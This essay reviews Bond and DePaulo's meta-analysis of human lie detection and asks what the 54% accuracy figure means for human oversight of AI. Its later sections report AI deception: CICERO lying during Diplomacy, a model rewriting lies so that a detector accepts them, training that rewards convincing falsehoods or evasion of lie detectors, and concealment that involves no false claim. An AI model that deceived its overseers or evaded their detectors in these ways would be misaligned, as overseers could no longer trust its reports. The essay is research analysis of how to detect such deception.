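# Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of human lie detection, and what it implies for overseeing AI

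## The 2006 meta-analysis: what was measured and what 54% means

People who judge whether a stranger is lying are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled more than sixty years of experiments to reach this figure, which is the best-known finding in the psychology of deception detection. It is now cited well outside psychology, including in arguments about whether people could catch a deceptive AI system.

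### The experiments and the pooling

In a lie-detection experiment, the experimenter arranges for people called senders to make some true statements and some false ones. Judges (called "receivers" in the 2006 paper) watch, hear or read the statements and decide which are lies. The experimenter can then mark each verdict right or wrong. In the typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements, one from each of 16 senders, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. About two thirds of the groups of judges both saw and heard the senders. Most judges were college students, and only about one group in eight had any special incentive to do well.

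Experimenters usually score accuracy as percentage correct, the average of the share of truths that a judge calls true and the share of lies that the judge calls false. A judge who calls every statement true gets 100% on the truths and 0% on the lies, and so scores 50%, the same as expected from flipping a coin. Some experimenters instead ask judges to rate statements on an honesty scale, and measure accuracy as the gap between the average ratings of truths and lies.

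A meta-analysis combines the results of many such studies. It estimates their average result, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies, and how much of the variation between them is more than sampling chance would produce. Earlier reviews were smaller. Robert Kraut found a mean of 57% correct in 10 experiments in 1980, and Aldert Vrij found 56.6% in 39 later studies in 2000. Bond and DePaulo looked for every English-language report available before September 2005. They found 206 documents, the earliest from 1941, of which 73 were unpublished. These covered 384 independent samples of judges, with 24,483 judges assessing 6,651 statements by 4,435 senders.

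Bond and DePaulo included only studies in which judges and senders were strangers and judges decided in real time. They left out any study that trained judges, told them what to attend to, or gave them aids such as polygraph records or a systematic coding of the statement's content. They also excluded experiments in which judges saw only lies or only truths, participants under 17, and senders who were playing the part of an imaginary person. The average therefore measures how accurately unaided adults judge a stranger's statement after one brief look, with no chance to check it against anything else.

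### The average and the spread

In 292 of the samples, judges sorted statements into lies and truths. The unweighted average was 53.98% correct. Weighting the samples by their precision gave 53.46%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.31% to 53.59%. That interval is well above 50%, so luck cannot account for the result. Selective publishing does not seem to explain it either, since published studies averaged 53.19% and unpublished ones 53.75%.

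Accuracy in individual samples ranged from 31% to 73%, but most of the extreme results came from small studies. When Bond and DePaulo plotted each sample's accuracy against the number of judgments behind it, the points formed a funnel, widely scattered for small samples and close together for large ones. The largest sample, in which 161 judges made 64 judgments each, scored 54.30%. Sampling of judges accounted for about 45% of the variance between studies. The remaining variation had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, which would put the underlying accuracy of most experimental set-ups somewhere between 45% and 63%.

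Levine et al. (2021) found that adding judgments stabilizes results more than adding participants, and that experiments with very few senders may produce findings that apply only to those senders. A 70% score from a short test with a handful of liars is therefore weak evidence of unusual skill.

### Two hundred statements

For 207 samples, Bond and DePaulo could separate accuracy on truths from accuracy on lies. Judges correctly accepted 61.34% of the truths and correctly rejected 47.55% of the lies. Suppose that judges with these rates, rounded to 61% and 48%, assess 100 truths and 100 lies:

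| | Judged true | Judged a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 100 truths | 61 | 39 |
| 100 lies | 52 | 48 |

They get 61 truths and 48 lies right, or 109 of 200 (54.5%). That is nine more than they would get on average by flipping a coin. The headline figure of 53.98% is slightly lower because it draws on the larger set of 292 samples.

The judges said "true" 113 times, although only 100 statements were true. This is truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than false, regardless of whether they are true. It raises accuracy on truths and lowers it on lies, which these judges identified less than half the time. Across studies, Bond and DePaulo found practically no relation between how often judges said "true" and how often they were right (a correlation of −0.008). In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to mistake more truths for lies, because they were more suspicious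 overall.

The columns of the same table show how far to trust a verdict. Of the 87 statements judged to be lies, 48 were lies, about 55%. Of the 113 judged true, 61 were true, about 54%. Bond and DePaulo's own averages, from 187 samples with equal numbers of lies and truths, were 55.84% and 54.12%.

These column figures hold only when half of the statements are lies. The share of statements in a setting that are lies is its base rate, and experimenters set it at 50% in 343 of the 384 samples. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes the same data and examines the consequences of that choice. The veracity effect is people's higher accuracy in judging truths than lies.

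Suppose the judges' rates stay the same, but only 10 of the 200 statements are lies. The judges now accept 116 of the 190 truths and catch about 5 of the 10 lies, so some 60% of their verdicts are right. But they call 79 statements lies, and about fifteen in sixteen of those accusations are wrong. Someone who believed every statement would be right 95% of the time but catch no lies. If nearly every statement were a lie, about 48% of verdicts would be right. Bond and DePaulo also give estimates of roughly 60% and 48%, on the condition that judges are no more suspicious where lying is common. They doubt that this holds in everyday life, where people have some sense of how much lying to expect and liars can seek out trusting company.

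### Separating skill from bias

Because percentage correct mixes the two kinds of error, statisticians often prefer a measure from signal detection theory called d′ ("d-prime"). The theory assumes that each statement gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression of honesty. Truths produce a bell-shaped spread of impressions, and lies produce another centred a little lower. The judge sets a threshold and calls everything above it true. A trusting judge sets a lower threshold than a suspicious one, but the threshold doesn't affect the curves. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′. If it is zero, lies and truths look alike to the judge, and no threshold can separate them.

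The calculation needs only the two rates from the table:

d′ = z(share of truths judged true) − z(share of lies judged true)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The pooled rates of 61.34% and 52.45% give a d′ of 0.29 − 0.06, or about 0.23. Bond and DePaulo computed d′ for each of the 207 samples and found a mean of 0.24.

A given d′ also sets a ceiling on percentage correct. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the best threshold is midway between the two curves, half of d′ from each centre. For a d′ of 0.24, that is 0.12 standard deviations, and an unbiased judge would be right 54.8% of the time. Judges in these samples scored 54.45%, so truth bias lowered their accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point. Reaching 90% would require a d′ of about 2.6, more than ten times what Bond and DePaulo found.

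Percentage correct can still mislead in a single experiment. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) warn in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* that it can confuse accuracy with bias. For example, a judge with a d′ of 0.24 who accepts 90% of truths will catch only about 15% of lies and score 52.4%, while an unbiased judge with the same d′ will score 54.8%. The problem is slight across the 2006 data because few samples were that biased. Percentage correct and d′ had a correlation of 0.988 across studies.

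### Is the effect trivial?

Psychologists commonly describe 54% as barely better than chance. Bond himself calls it "hardly impressive" in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011). But in the 2006 paper, Bond and DePaulo also write that the difference between how judges treat truths and lies, about 0.40 standard deviations, is larger than some 60% of the effects that social psychologists study.

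That claim uses the standardised mean difference, d, which is different from d′. For studies with ratings, d is the average honesty rating of truths minus the average rating of lies, divided by a standard deviation that usually reflects how much judges differ from one another. For studies with true-or-false verdicts, d is calculated from the shares of truths and lies judged true. Earlier reviews using d had reported values of 0.86, 1.07 and 1.14, which would make lie detection one of the stronger effects in social psychology, while reviews using percentages repeatedly found that people performed close to chance. Bond and DePaulo set out partly to resolve this conflict. With far more data, they found a weighted mean d of 0.39, less than half of any of those earlier values.

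Bond and DePaulo compared the effect with average effects from 474 lines of research in social psychology. They place 0.40 above half of those averages in one passage and 0.39 above the 60th percentile in another. These placements are not entirely consistent, but on either one the effect is of ordinary size for the field.

Both descriptions are true because they compare the same small gap with different quantities. Judges call about 61% of truths true and about 52% of lies true, a gap of nine percentage points. Perfect judgment would produce a gap of 100 points. The d statistic instead divides the nine points by the spread of scores among judges, which is more than twenty points, giving about 0.4. Much of that spread is luck, since two equally skilled judges who each assess eight truths may easily accept four and six of them, a difference of 25 points. Longer tests would reduce this random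 variation, so the same nine-point gap would give a larger d even though no single verdict was more reliable. Because judges' scores average over several statements, d is also higher than the d′ of 0.24, which is based on individual statements.

*How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a newer reanalysis of 14 experiments with 2,349 participants and 32,776 judgments from five countries, also finds detection poor in absolute terms but statistically well above chance. The effect size d is a sensible measure for a psychologist asking whether behaviour and speech carry any information about lying, and it shows that they do, but someone who has to act on a particular verdict needs the percentages. Bond and DePaulo write that no attempt to improve the experiments had produced detection rates of much practical use.

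### What moved accuracy, and by how much

Bond and DePaulo also examined conditions that might make lies easier or harder to spot. The best evidence comes from experiments that varied one condition while holding the rest fixed. They supplemented it by comparing all the studies that had a condition with all those that lacked it. These comparisons use more data, but other differences between the studies can affect the results. In the table below, a positive d means judges were more accurate in the condition named first.

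| Comparison | Controlled comparisons | Difference in accuracy (d) | Percentage correct across all studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone vs. video with sound | 58 | −0.44 | 50.52 vs. 54.03 |
| Video alone vs. sound alone | 34 | −0.37 | 50.52 vs. 53.01 |
| Video alone vs. written transcript | 10 | −0.28 | not reported |
| Motivated vs. unmotivated sender | 42 | 0.17 | 53.85 vs. 53.36 |
| Prepared vs. unprepared sender | 24 | −0.14 | 53.70 vs. 53.18 |
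| Prior exposure to sender vs. none | 21 | 0.24 | 54.22 vs. 53.35 |
| Expert vs. non-expert judge | 20 | −0.03 | 54.51 vs. 53.31 |

The medium made the largest difference. Judges who saw silent video were practically guessing, and adding the sender's words brought their accuracy up to the usual level. Accuracy from transcripts did not differ significantly from accuracy with sound alone or with sound and video, so a judge who only reads a statement loses little or no accuracy by not seeing the person who made it.

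In the controlled experiments, lies were somewhat easier to tell from truths when senders were motivated to be believed. That difference did not appear across the whole literature, where motivated senders instead looked less honest whether or not they were lying. On silent video, judges called 54% of unmotivated senders truthful but only 47% of motivated ones. Motivation made no significant difference to how honest senders sounded.

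Giving senders time to prepare made their lies slightly harder to detect in controlled comparisons, but the comparison across studies gave mixed results. Prior exposure to the sender helped judges more consistently. Those who had already seen or heard the sender were right 55.91% of the time, against 52.26% for those who had not. In the wider literature, judges also called familiar senders truthful more often. Judges were even more trusting when the sender was talking to them, believing 65% of what they heard, compared with about 56% for onlookers, although controlled experiments found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

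Expertise did not help people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo counted as experts the 2,842 people whose occupations expose them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials and auditors. In the 20 comparisons where experts and non-experts judged the same statements, the experts did very slightly worse, a difference well within chance. Across all studies, experts appeared about one percentage point more accurate, but most of that lead disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. Experts were also more suspicious, judging 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for non-experts.

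## Why accuracy stays near 54% and what raises it

Judges might score low because they look for the wrong signs, because lies leave few signs, or because experiments leave out the information that exposes lies in ordinary life. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Training would help judges who look for the wrong signs, but it can do little if lies leave few signs.

### The tormented liar

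Bond and DePaulo trace many mistakes to a double standard. People see their own lies as small practical matters and feel little guilt about them, but they see other people's lies as moral failings. College students who rated 555 words for personality traits found "liar" the least desirable. Judges therefore expect a liar to look tormented, fidget, avoid eye contact and struggle to speak. Most liars don't feel tormented, so judges believe them. An honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved may look more like the liar judges expect.

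The double standard also makes judges slow to accuse, since calling a statement a lie implies that the speaker is a liar. Accusing someone is also risky for the accuser, because people see a hasty moral judgment as a strong reflection of the judge's character (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016).

Several of the 2006 results fit this account. Judges did little better than guess from silent video, where they had little but the stereotype to go on, and motivated senders looked less honest whether or not they were lying. But Bond and DePaulo took the double standard as a premise and did not regard their meta-analysis as a test of it. Reluctance to accuse cannot explain the low average, because it is a source of truth bias, and truth bias lowered accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point. The double standard could therefore keep accuracy down only through the stereotype, and only if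 judges rely on that stereotype.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

In *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, Hartwig and Bond tested whether people misjudge lies because they use the wrong cues or because good cues are scarce. They used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study judgments based on uncertain signs, such as a doctor's diagnosis from symptoms. The model compares how strongly each cue correlates with lying and how strongly it correlates with the judge's verdict. If judges use the wrong cues, the two sets of correlations will not match. If good cues are scarce, the correlations with lying will be small however well judges use the cues.

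When researchers asked people in 58 countries how they spot liars, averted gaze was the most common answer in 51 of them, yet eye contact has practically no relation to lying. People's verdicts depend more on other cues. Hartwig and Bond correlated 66 cues with judges' verdicts across 153 samples of senders, and eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15 with being judged a liar. The correlations were much stronger for seeming incompetent (0.59), seeming ambivalent (0.49) and telling an implausible story (0.47).

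Hartwig and Bond compared how strongly 57 cues correlated with judges' verdicts and with actual lying. The two sets of correlations were themselves correlated at 0.59, rising to 0.72 in 25 samples where the same study had measured both. Judges never mistook a sign of honesty for a sign of lying, or the reverse, but they gave cues too much weight. The average cue had a correlation of 0.25 with verdicts and only 0.09 with lying. Seeming incompetent was an extreme case, with a correlation of just 0.02 with lying, though only three studies had measured that correlation.

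Judges usually have several cues at once, so Hartwig and Bond also split accuracy into three parts:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of verdicts × match

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

All of these numbers are correlations. The 0.36 is how well a statistical combination of cues predicts whether the sender lied, the 0.63 is how well such a combination predicts the verdict, and the 0.93 is how closely the two predictions agree. In 249 studies of other kinds of human judgment, the corresponding averages were 0.80, 0.81 and 0.80, and accuracy was 0.56. Judges of lies thus seem to match their verdicts to the available cues at least as well as other judges do, but their cues are so much weaker that even a judge who used them perfectly would reach an accuracy correlation of only 0.36.

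The 0.93 is the least certain of these figures. Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the other two numbers, which came from different sets of studies. The division assumes that what the cues fail to explain about lying is unrelated to what they fail to explain about verdicts. If the two are slightly related, as they are in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86, but weak cues would still be the main constraint.

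Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, objects that this approach treats cues as independent, when people respond to a sender's whole demeanour, in which many cues occur together. But he agrees that cues are weak. His *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (2018) shows that their measured effects have shrunk as evidence has accumulated. A 1981 meta-analysis put the difference in vocal pitch between lies and truths at 2.26 standard deviations, and a larger one in 2003 put it at 0.21. The figure for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39.

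Lies contain fewer details than truths, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations across 24 studies. This is one of the strongest cues among those that researchers have tested at least ten times. A judge who relied on it alone, with the best possible threshold, would be right about 56% of the time.

These results help explain why training does so little. Hartwig and Bond cite an experiment in which training people in either real or fake cues slightly improved their performance, which suggests that the effort of being trained matters more than its content. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) found that people's beliefs about verbal cues were associated with how well they detected truths, but not lies.

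### Judges are alike, and senders are not

If judges had few cues but some people were gifted at reading them, accuracy would vary widely between judges. Bond and DePaulo looked for such differences in a second meta-analysis of 247 samples, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008). After they removed the spread in scores that luck alone would produce, the standard deviation in ability was less than one percentage point. The best judges scored no higher than the luckiest of many equally skilled judges would.

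Judges differed more in how readily they believed people than in how well they detected lies. Senders differed in how detectable their lies were and in how honest they seemed, whether or not they were lying. The sender's apparent honesty affected the verdict more than any other individual difference did. An experimenter can therefore lower accuracy by choosing truthful senders who seem dishonest and liars who seem sincere. Levine (2019) reports having designed experiments that reliably produce accuracy below chance.

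Levine had already proposed in *A Few Transparent Liars* (2010) that differences between senders could account for the 54% average. On this view, most people lie well enough that judges can only guess, but a few give themselves away. If judges always read 8 senders in 100 correctly and guess on the other 92, they will on average be right about those 8 and 46 of the rest, for a total of 54. This would explain why averages are so often slightly above 50%, and why accuracy depends so little on who is judging.

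The 2008 results are consistent with this account but do not establish it, because the average would be the same if every liar showed a faint cue. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need many lies and truths from each sender. If Levine is right, judges should almost always be correct about a small group of senders and correct about the rest near 50% of the time.

Levine's broader account, truth-default theory, holds that people usually believe what they hear without considering whether it is true. This works well because most communication is honest, and a small number of prolific liars tell a large share of the lies. People lie mainly when the truth would keep them from getting something they want. Listeners become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an inconsistency, an apparent motive or a warning from someone else.

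Truth-default theory and the double standard both predict truth bias, but for different reasons. In Levine's theory, the possibility of a lie usually doesn't come to mind, while in Bond and DePaulo's account, people consider it but hesitate to accuse anyone. Laboratory experiments are a poor way to compare the two explanations because experimenters ask judges whether each statement is a lie. Bond and DePaulo suspect that people are more trusting in daily life than in the experiments they analyzed, where judges called 56% of statements true.

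### Time, evidence and motive

Bond and DePaulo reject the complaint that deception experiments are trivial, citing studies of murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies during criminal interrogations. But they admit that the experiments leave out much of what people use to detect lies outside the laboratory. Judges must decide on the spot, without gathering more information. They usually do not know what the sender stands to gain, whereas jurors who learn that an expert was paid discount the expert's testimony. Experimenters also require every sender to lie, including people who seldom would, so judges cannot rely on a sender's reputation for honesty.

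*How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), by Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues, suggests how much these omissions matter. Park and colleagues asked students to recall a time they discovered that someone had lied to them. According to Bond and DePaulo's summary, people rarely said that the liar's behaviour at the time had revealed the lie. They had usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people. These recollections cover only lies that people discovered, so they do not show what share of all lies come to light.

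### Experiments that passed 70%

Researchers have since given judges some of the missing information. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) describes Levine's distinction between passive lie detection, in which a judge only observes, and active methods that draw on motives, evidence and confessions.

The simplest way to raise accuracy is to tell judges more about the situation. In *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (2010), J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw gave some judges background facts to check a sender's statements against. Across five groups of students, 274 in all, and a group of 31 experts, accuracy averaged 75% with the background facts and 57% without them.

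An interviewer can also use evidence to draw out a contradiction. In a mock theft that Hartwig and Bond describe, every participant touched a briefcase and some stole a wallet from it. When interviewers first revealed that they had found the participant's fingerprints on the briefcase, guilty and innocent people both gave plausible reasons for touching it, and judges could not tell them apart. When interviewers did not mention the fingerprints and asked whether the person had touched a briefcase, liars often denied being near it.

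In 2006, Hartwig and colleagues taught this technique to half of a group of 82 police trainees. Each trainee then interviewed one mock suspect and decided whether that person was lying. Of the trainees who had learned the technique, 85% were right (35 of 41), compared with 56% of the others (23 of 41). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The highest scores come from active questioning. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, Levine and colleagues (2014) used a trivia game in which participants had a chance to cheat for a cash prize. An expert then interviewed them about it and judged all 33 correctly. A judge with the usual 54% accuracy would have about a 1 in 700 million chance of doing that. The 136 students who watched recordings of the interviews were right 79% of the time. In a second experiment, five other experts conducted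 89 interviews and were about 98% accurate, and 34 students who watched a sample of those interviews reached 94%. The students had no special skill, so the experts' questions must have drawn out answers that almost anyone could use.

Bond and DePaulo wrote in 2006 that researchers occasionally find an accuracy rate of about 70% and announce a breakthrough. They considered "random variation" the most plausible explanation, because such scores came from short tests and from only some of the judges or tests in a study. This is a good reply to claims that certain people or professions can spot liars by watching them, and the 2008 analysis strengthens it. The explanation does not apply to the later experiments, where judges had background facts, evidence or skilled questioning, some of the things Bond and DePaulo said the earlier research lacked. The improvement also recurred across separate groups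 of judges, and the 75% average for judges given background facts is higher than the best of the 292 samples in the 2006 data.

These rates may still not carry over fully to real investigations. The trivia game involves one known kind of misconduct, so the interviewers knew what any lie would be about. Many real investigators do not know that, and they may have no facts to check an answer against.

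### Automated detectors of human lies

A computer program might find patterns in wording that people miss. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to build such programs. Across 3,653 models tested on 97 datasets, average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). For an unbiased detector, this corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, more than five times the average for human judges in the 2006 data.

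People do about as well when they use structured methods. Trained coders who score a transcript for features such as detail reach about 70% accuracy. Interviewers who make lying more mentally demanding, for example by asking for the story in reverse order, reach 71%, compared with 56% in standard interviews. Loconte and colleagues infer a ceiling of 70–75% for detecting lies from words. Newer kinds of model have not raised that ceiling, and large language models did slightly worse than older statistical methods after adjustment for other differences between studies.

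Even 74.4% may overstate how accurate the detectors are. Only about 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and about a quarter relied on inferred labels, which sometimes came from human judges' impressions. Researchers tested only 24% of the models on a different dataset from the one used in training, and adjusted accuracy for those models was about five percentage points lower than for models tested by splitting a single dataset. More than 40% of the reports were about fake reviews, and a detector that recognizes fake hotel reviews may be of little use in a police interview.

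When lies are rare, these detectors have the same problem people do. Suppose a detector is right about 74.4% of both truths and lies, and 10 of 200 statements are lies. It will catch about 7 of the lies but also flag about 49 truths, so roughly seven in eight of the statements it flags will be true.

General-purpose chatbots have done worse than models trained for the task. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judge human senders in 12 studies, and its best result was 57.7%. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, collected 39,200 judgments from four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were 54.6% accurate on their own and 54.5% when they could look up passages from the main theories of deception. The choice of theory did change their bias,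 as they called 88% of statements true when given papers on truth-default theory and only 32% when given papers on an approach that looks for checkable details. These were not the strongest models of 2026, so better ones may score higher. But the models had to judge the statements without evidence or confessions, which Markowitz and Levine say are the best ways to detect a lie.

An accurate lie detector can still fail to help the person using it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read ten written accounts of events such as car accidents and missed deadlines. Each account came with a simulated AI detector's verdict and confidence score. Half of the accounts were truthful, and the other half mixed lies with truth. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

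Loconte and colleagues measured performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The accurate detector scored 0.90 by itself, but the participants who used it scored 0.76, so they would have put about 24 in 100 such pairs in the wrong order, compared with 10 for the detector. With the weak detector, human involvement made no real difference.

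Participants followed the accurate detector more than the weak one, but they departed further from its verdicts as its confidence rose, especially when it classified a statement as a lie. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people's overconfidence in their own lie detection, and also discuss people's tendency to assume that others are truthful and the social consequences of an accusation. An earlier experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere had a similar result. Their detector was 69% accurate, but letting people adjust or overrule it reduced accuracy to chance.

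People sometimes accept an accusation from a machine. In a 2024 experiment by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, participants who chose to see a detector's predictions were more likely to follow its accusations than participants who saw them automatically. Participants in Loconte and colleagues' experiment had only the written account and the detector's output, so the result may not apply to an investigator who can check an accusation against other evidence.

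## How the figure is used about AI oversight, and which conditions carry over

An overseer is a person responsible for checking what an AI system says or does. If people can barely tell when a stranger is lying, an overseer might do no better with an AI system. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Unaided people barely distinguish strangers' lies from truths.
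2. AI systems can lie at least as convincingly as people.
3. Overseers judge AI systems under conditions no more favourable than those in the experiments with strangers.
4. So overseers cannot rely on unaided judgment to catch an AI system's lies.

Bond and DePaulo's data support the first premise well but provide no evidence about the other two. The third premise is easy to leave unstated, but the conclusion depends on it, because people judged human lies much more accurately when they had background facts or evidence, or when the questioning was skilled.

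*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) collected early evidence for the second premise. Meta had tried to make CICERO, its system for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, largely honest, but CICERO promised to defend one player after planning with another to attack that player. When someone asked where it had been during a ten-minute outage, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Such cases show that AI systems can produce plausible lies, but not whether people catch them less often than human lies.

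In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and a language model rewrite statements to mislead an automated lie detector, with up to ten tries at each statement. The detector eventually accepted as true 90.6% of the lies that the model rewrote, compared with 52.7% of those that people rewrote, although the model was far worse than people at making truths look false. The model's success against a program may not carry over to human judges. Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) report some direct evidence in *RogueAI*, from a game in which people questioned two chatbots and picked the lying one 56.6% of the time. The second premise is therefore plausible, at least for brief conversations.

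### Who cites the 2006 paper

Searches of the alignment literature turn up no paper that rests a case about AI oversight on Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis. The researchers who cite it in work involving AI are mostly studying human lies:

- Pfründer and colleagues cite it for the claim that the average person relying on intuition detects deception barely above chance.
- Loconte and colleagues cite it for the finding that expertise does not significantly improve detection.
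- Markowitz and Levine cite it as an example of research on human ability, before turning to AI systems as judges of human statements.
- *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an economics paper on AI advice for spotting lies, refers readers to it as a meta-analysis of the field.
- Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, include it in their references. They found that people did no better than a coin flip.

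*RogueAI*, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) all bear on whether people can trust what AI systems say, but none of them cites the 2006 paper. The numbered argument is therefore a reconstruction of how the 54% figure would bear on oversight, not a summary of a published case.

### Judging a debate

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, come closest to asking Bond and DePaulo's question about AI. They discuss a proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the systems only to win. The hope is that lying would be a losing strategy, because an honest opponent could expose the flaw in a false argument, and that people could then reach correct answers they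 would not have found alone.

Debate depends on judges being able to tell which debater is being truthful. Irving and Askell suspect that debate would reward honesty if judges were good enough at following an argument and dropping a mistaken belief when someone exposes it. Below that threshold, judges would accept whatever confirms their biases, and debate would reward systems for exploiting those biases. Irving and Askell describe the threshold as an intuition and say it is unclear which side of it people are on. To find out, they proposed experiments with people as both debaters and the judge, since the AI systems of 2019 could not yet debate in ordinary language.

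They wanted these experiments to be free of tells, such as tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time it takes to invent a plausible lie. An honest person might win because of an opponent's tells, and that result would not apply to AI debaters. They also required that the judge have some facts to check. For example, if two debaters see the result of a coin flip and the judge does not, debating it is useless.

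Most of Bond and DePaulo's judges could watch and listen for tells, but they had no way to check what they heard. Irving and Askell would have rejected this setting for both reasons, so the 54% figure is poor evidence about how well people would judge a debate.

The loss of tells may matter less than it seems. Judges in the 2006 data did not do significantly worse with transcripts than with sound and video, and eye contact has practically no relation to lying. Losing methods that make lying hard is more serious. Irving and Askell describe a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and the judge sees only one pixel from each. The judge can ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because a human liar may struggle to invent them that fast. An AI system might have no such trouble, so interview techniques that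 rely on lying being hard may not work on it.

Judges can also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to sincerity. In an informal debate on theoretical computer science, the layperson who had followed it live misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell then let a judge ask questions throughout a second debate, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but the layperson in the first was wrong because of a misunderstanding, and the lie-detection experiments were not designed to study that kind of error.

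Irving and Askell also hoped to find or train "superjudges", like the amateurs who consistently outperform others at forecasting world events. Bond and DePaulo's 2008 analysis found that judges barely differed in their ability to spot liars by watching them, which is discouraging if superjudges would rely on that skill. But following an argument and checking its steps is a different skill, and people may vary in it much more.

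### Comparing the conditions

The third premise holds for some conditions of oversight and fails for others.

| Condition | Typical experiment in the 2006 data | Overseeing an AI system | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary cues | Face, voice and hesitation, all weak guides | Usually only text | Slightly harder |
| Sender's practice | Little chance to learn what judges believe | Training can reward whatever people believe | Harder |
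| Time | One brief look, typically 52 seconds | As long as overseers can afford | Easier |
| Records | None | Logs of past statements and actions | Easier |
| Questioning | Usually none | Repeated, from the same starting point | Easier |
| Checking | None | Possible for some claims | Easier |

Training is the strongest reason to expect overseers to do worse than 54%. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. A rater who cannot tell a convincing falsehood from the truth may reward the falsehood, which makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that the training signal is only a proxy for what developers want, and that models learn to exploit the difference.

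Human senders in a typical experiment have no comparable chance to adapt to their judges. Levine has pushed accuracy below chance just by selecting liars who seem sincere and truthful people who do not. Training on human approval could have a similar effect by selecting the lies that people find most believable, so people's accuracy at detecting an AI's lies could fall below 54%.

Adding an automated lie detector to training does not remove the danger. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) examines when such training produces honest models and when it produces models that evade the detector.

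The conditions in the remaining rows of the table favour the overseer. An overseer with a complete log can compare what a system claimed with what it did, and so discover lies from evidence after the event, as people usually do in ordinary life. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, considered this reasoning a sound way to label deception in the models of the time, but doubted that it would remain a complete solution.

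An overseer can also question an AI system in ways that are impossible with a person, because the conversation can be reset. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that asking GPT-3.5 about its lies was not enough, since it stood by them more than 80% of the time. They therefore wrote 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie and asked each one separately, resetting the conversation each time to the moment just after the lie. A simple statistical model then used the pattern of answers to estimate whether the system had lied.

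Pacchiardi and colleagues built this detector using only lies that they had instructed GPT-3.5 to tell. It also worked on other models, on models trained to lie, and on lies that a model told without instruction while playing a salesperson. Even some nonsensical questions helped it detect lies. The detector can return a model to the same moment for each of its 48 questions, which an interviewer cannot do with a human suspect. But the researchers did not test lies that emerge as a by-product of reinforcement learning, which are among those that most concern overseers. And because a program interpreted the answers, the results are little evidence of how well people could detect such lies unaided.

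Overseers don't always need to judge whether an AI system is sincere. Evans and colleagues distinguish honesty, which means saying what one believes, from truthfulness, which means saying what is true. An overseer can test truthfulness by checking a claim against the evidence, without knowing what the system believes. Evans and colleagues argue that this could take far fewer resources for AI systems than for people, because overseers can monitor AI systems more closely and automate part of the checking.

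That advantage shrinks as systems come to know more than their overseers. Evans and colleagues compare the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. An overseer may also have time to spend a day checking one statement, but not each of a million. And checking statements cannot reveal what a system leaves out. Researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog point out that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

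### When is an AI system lying?

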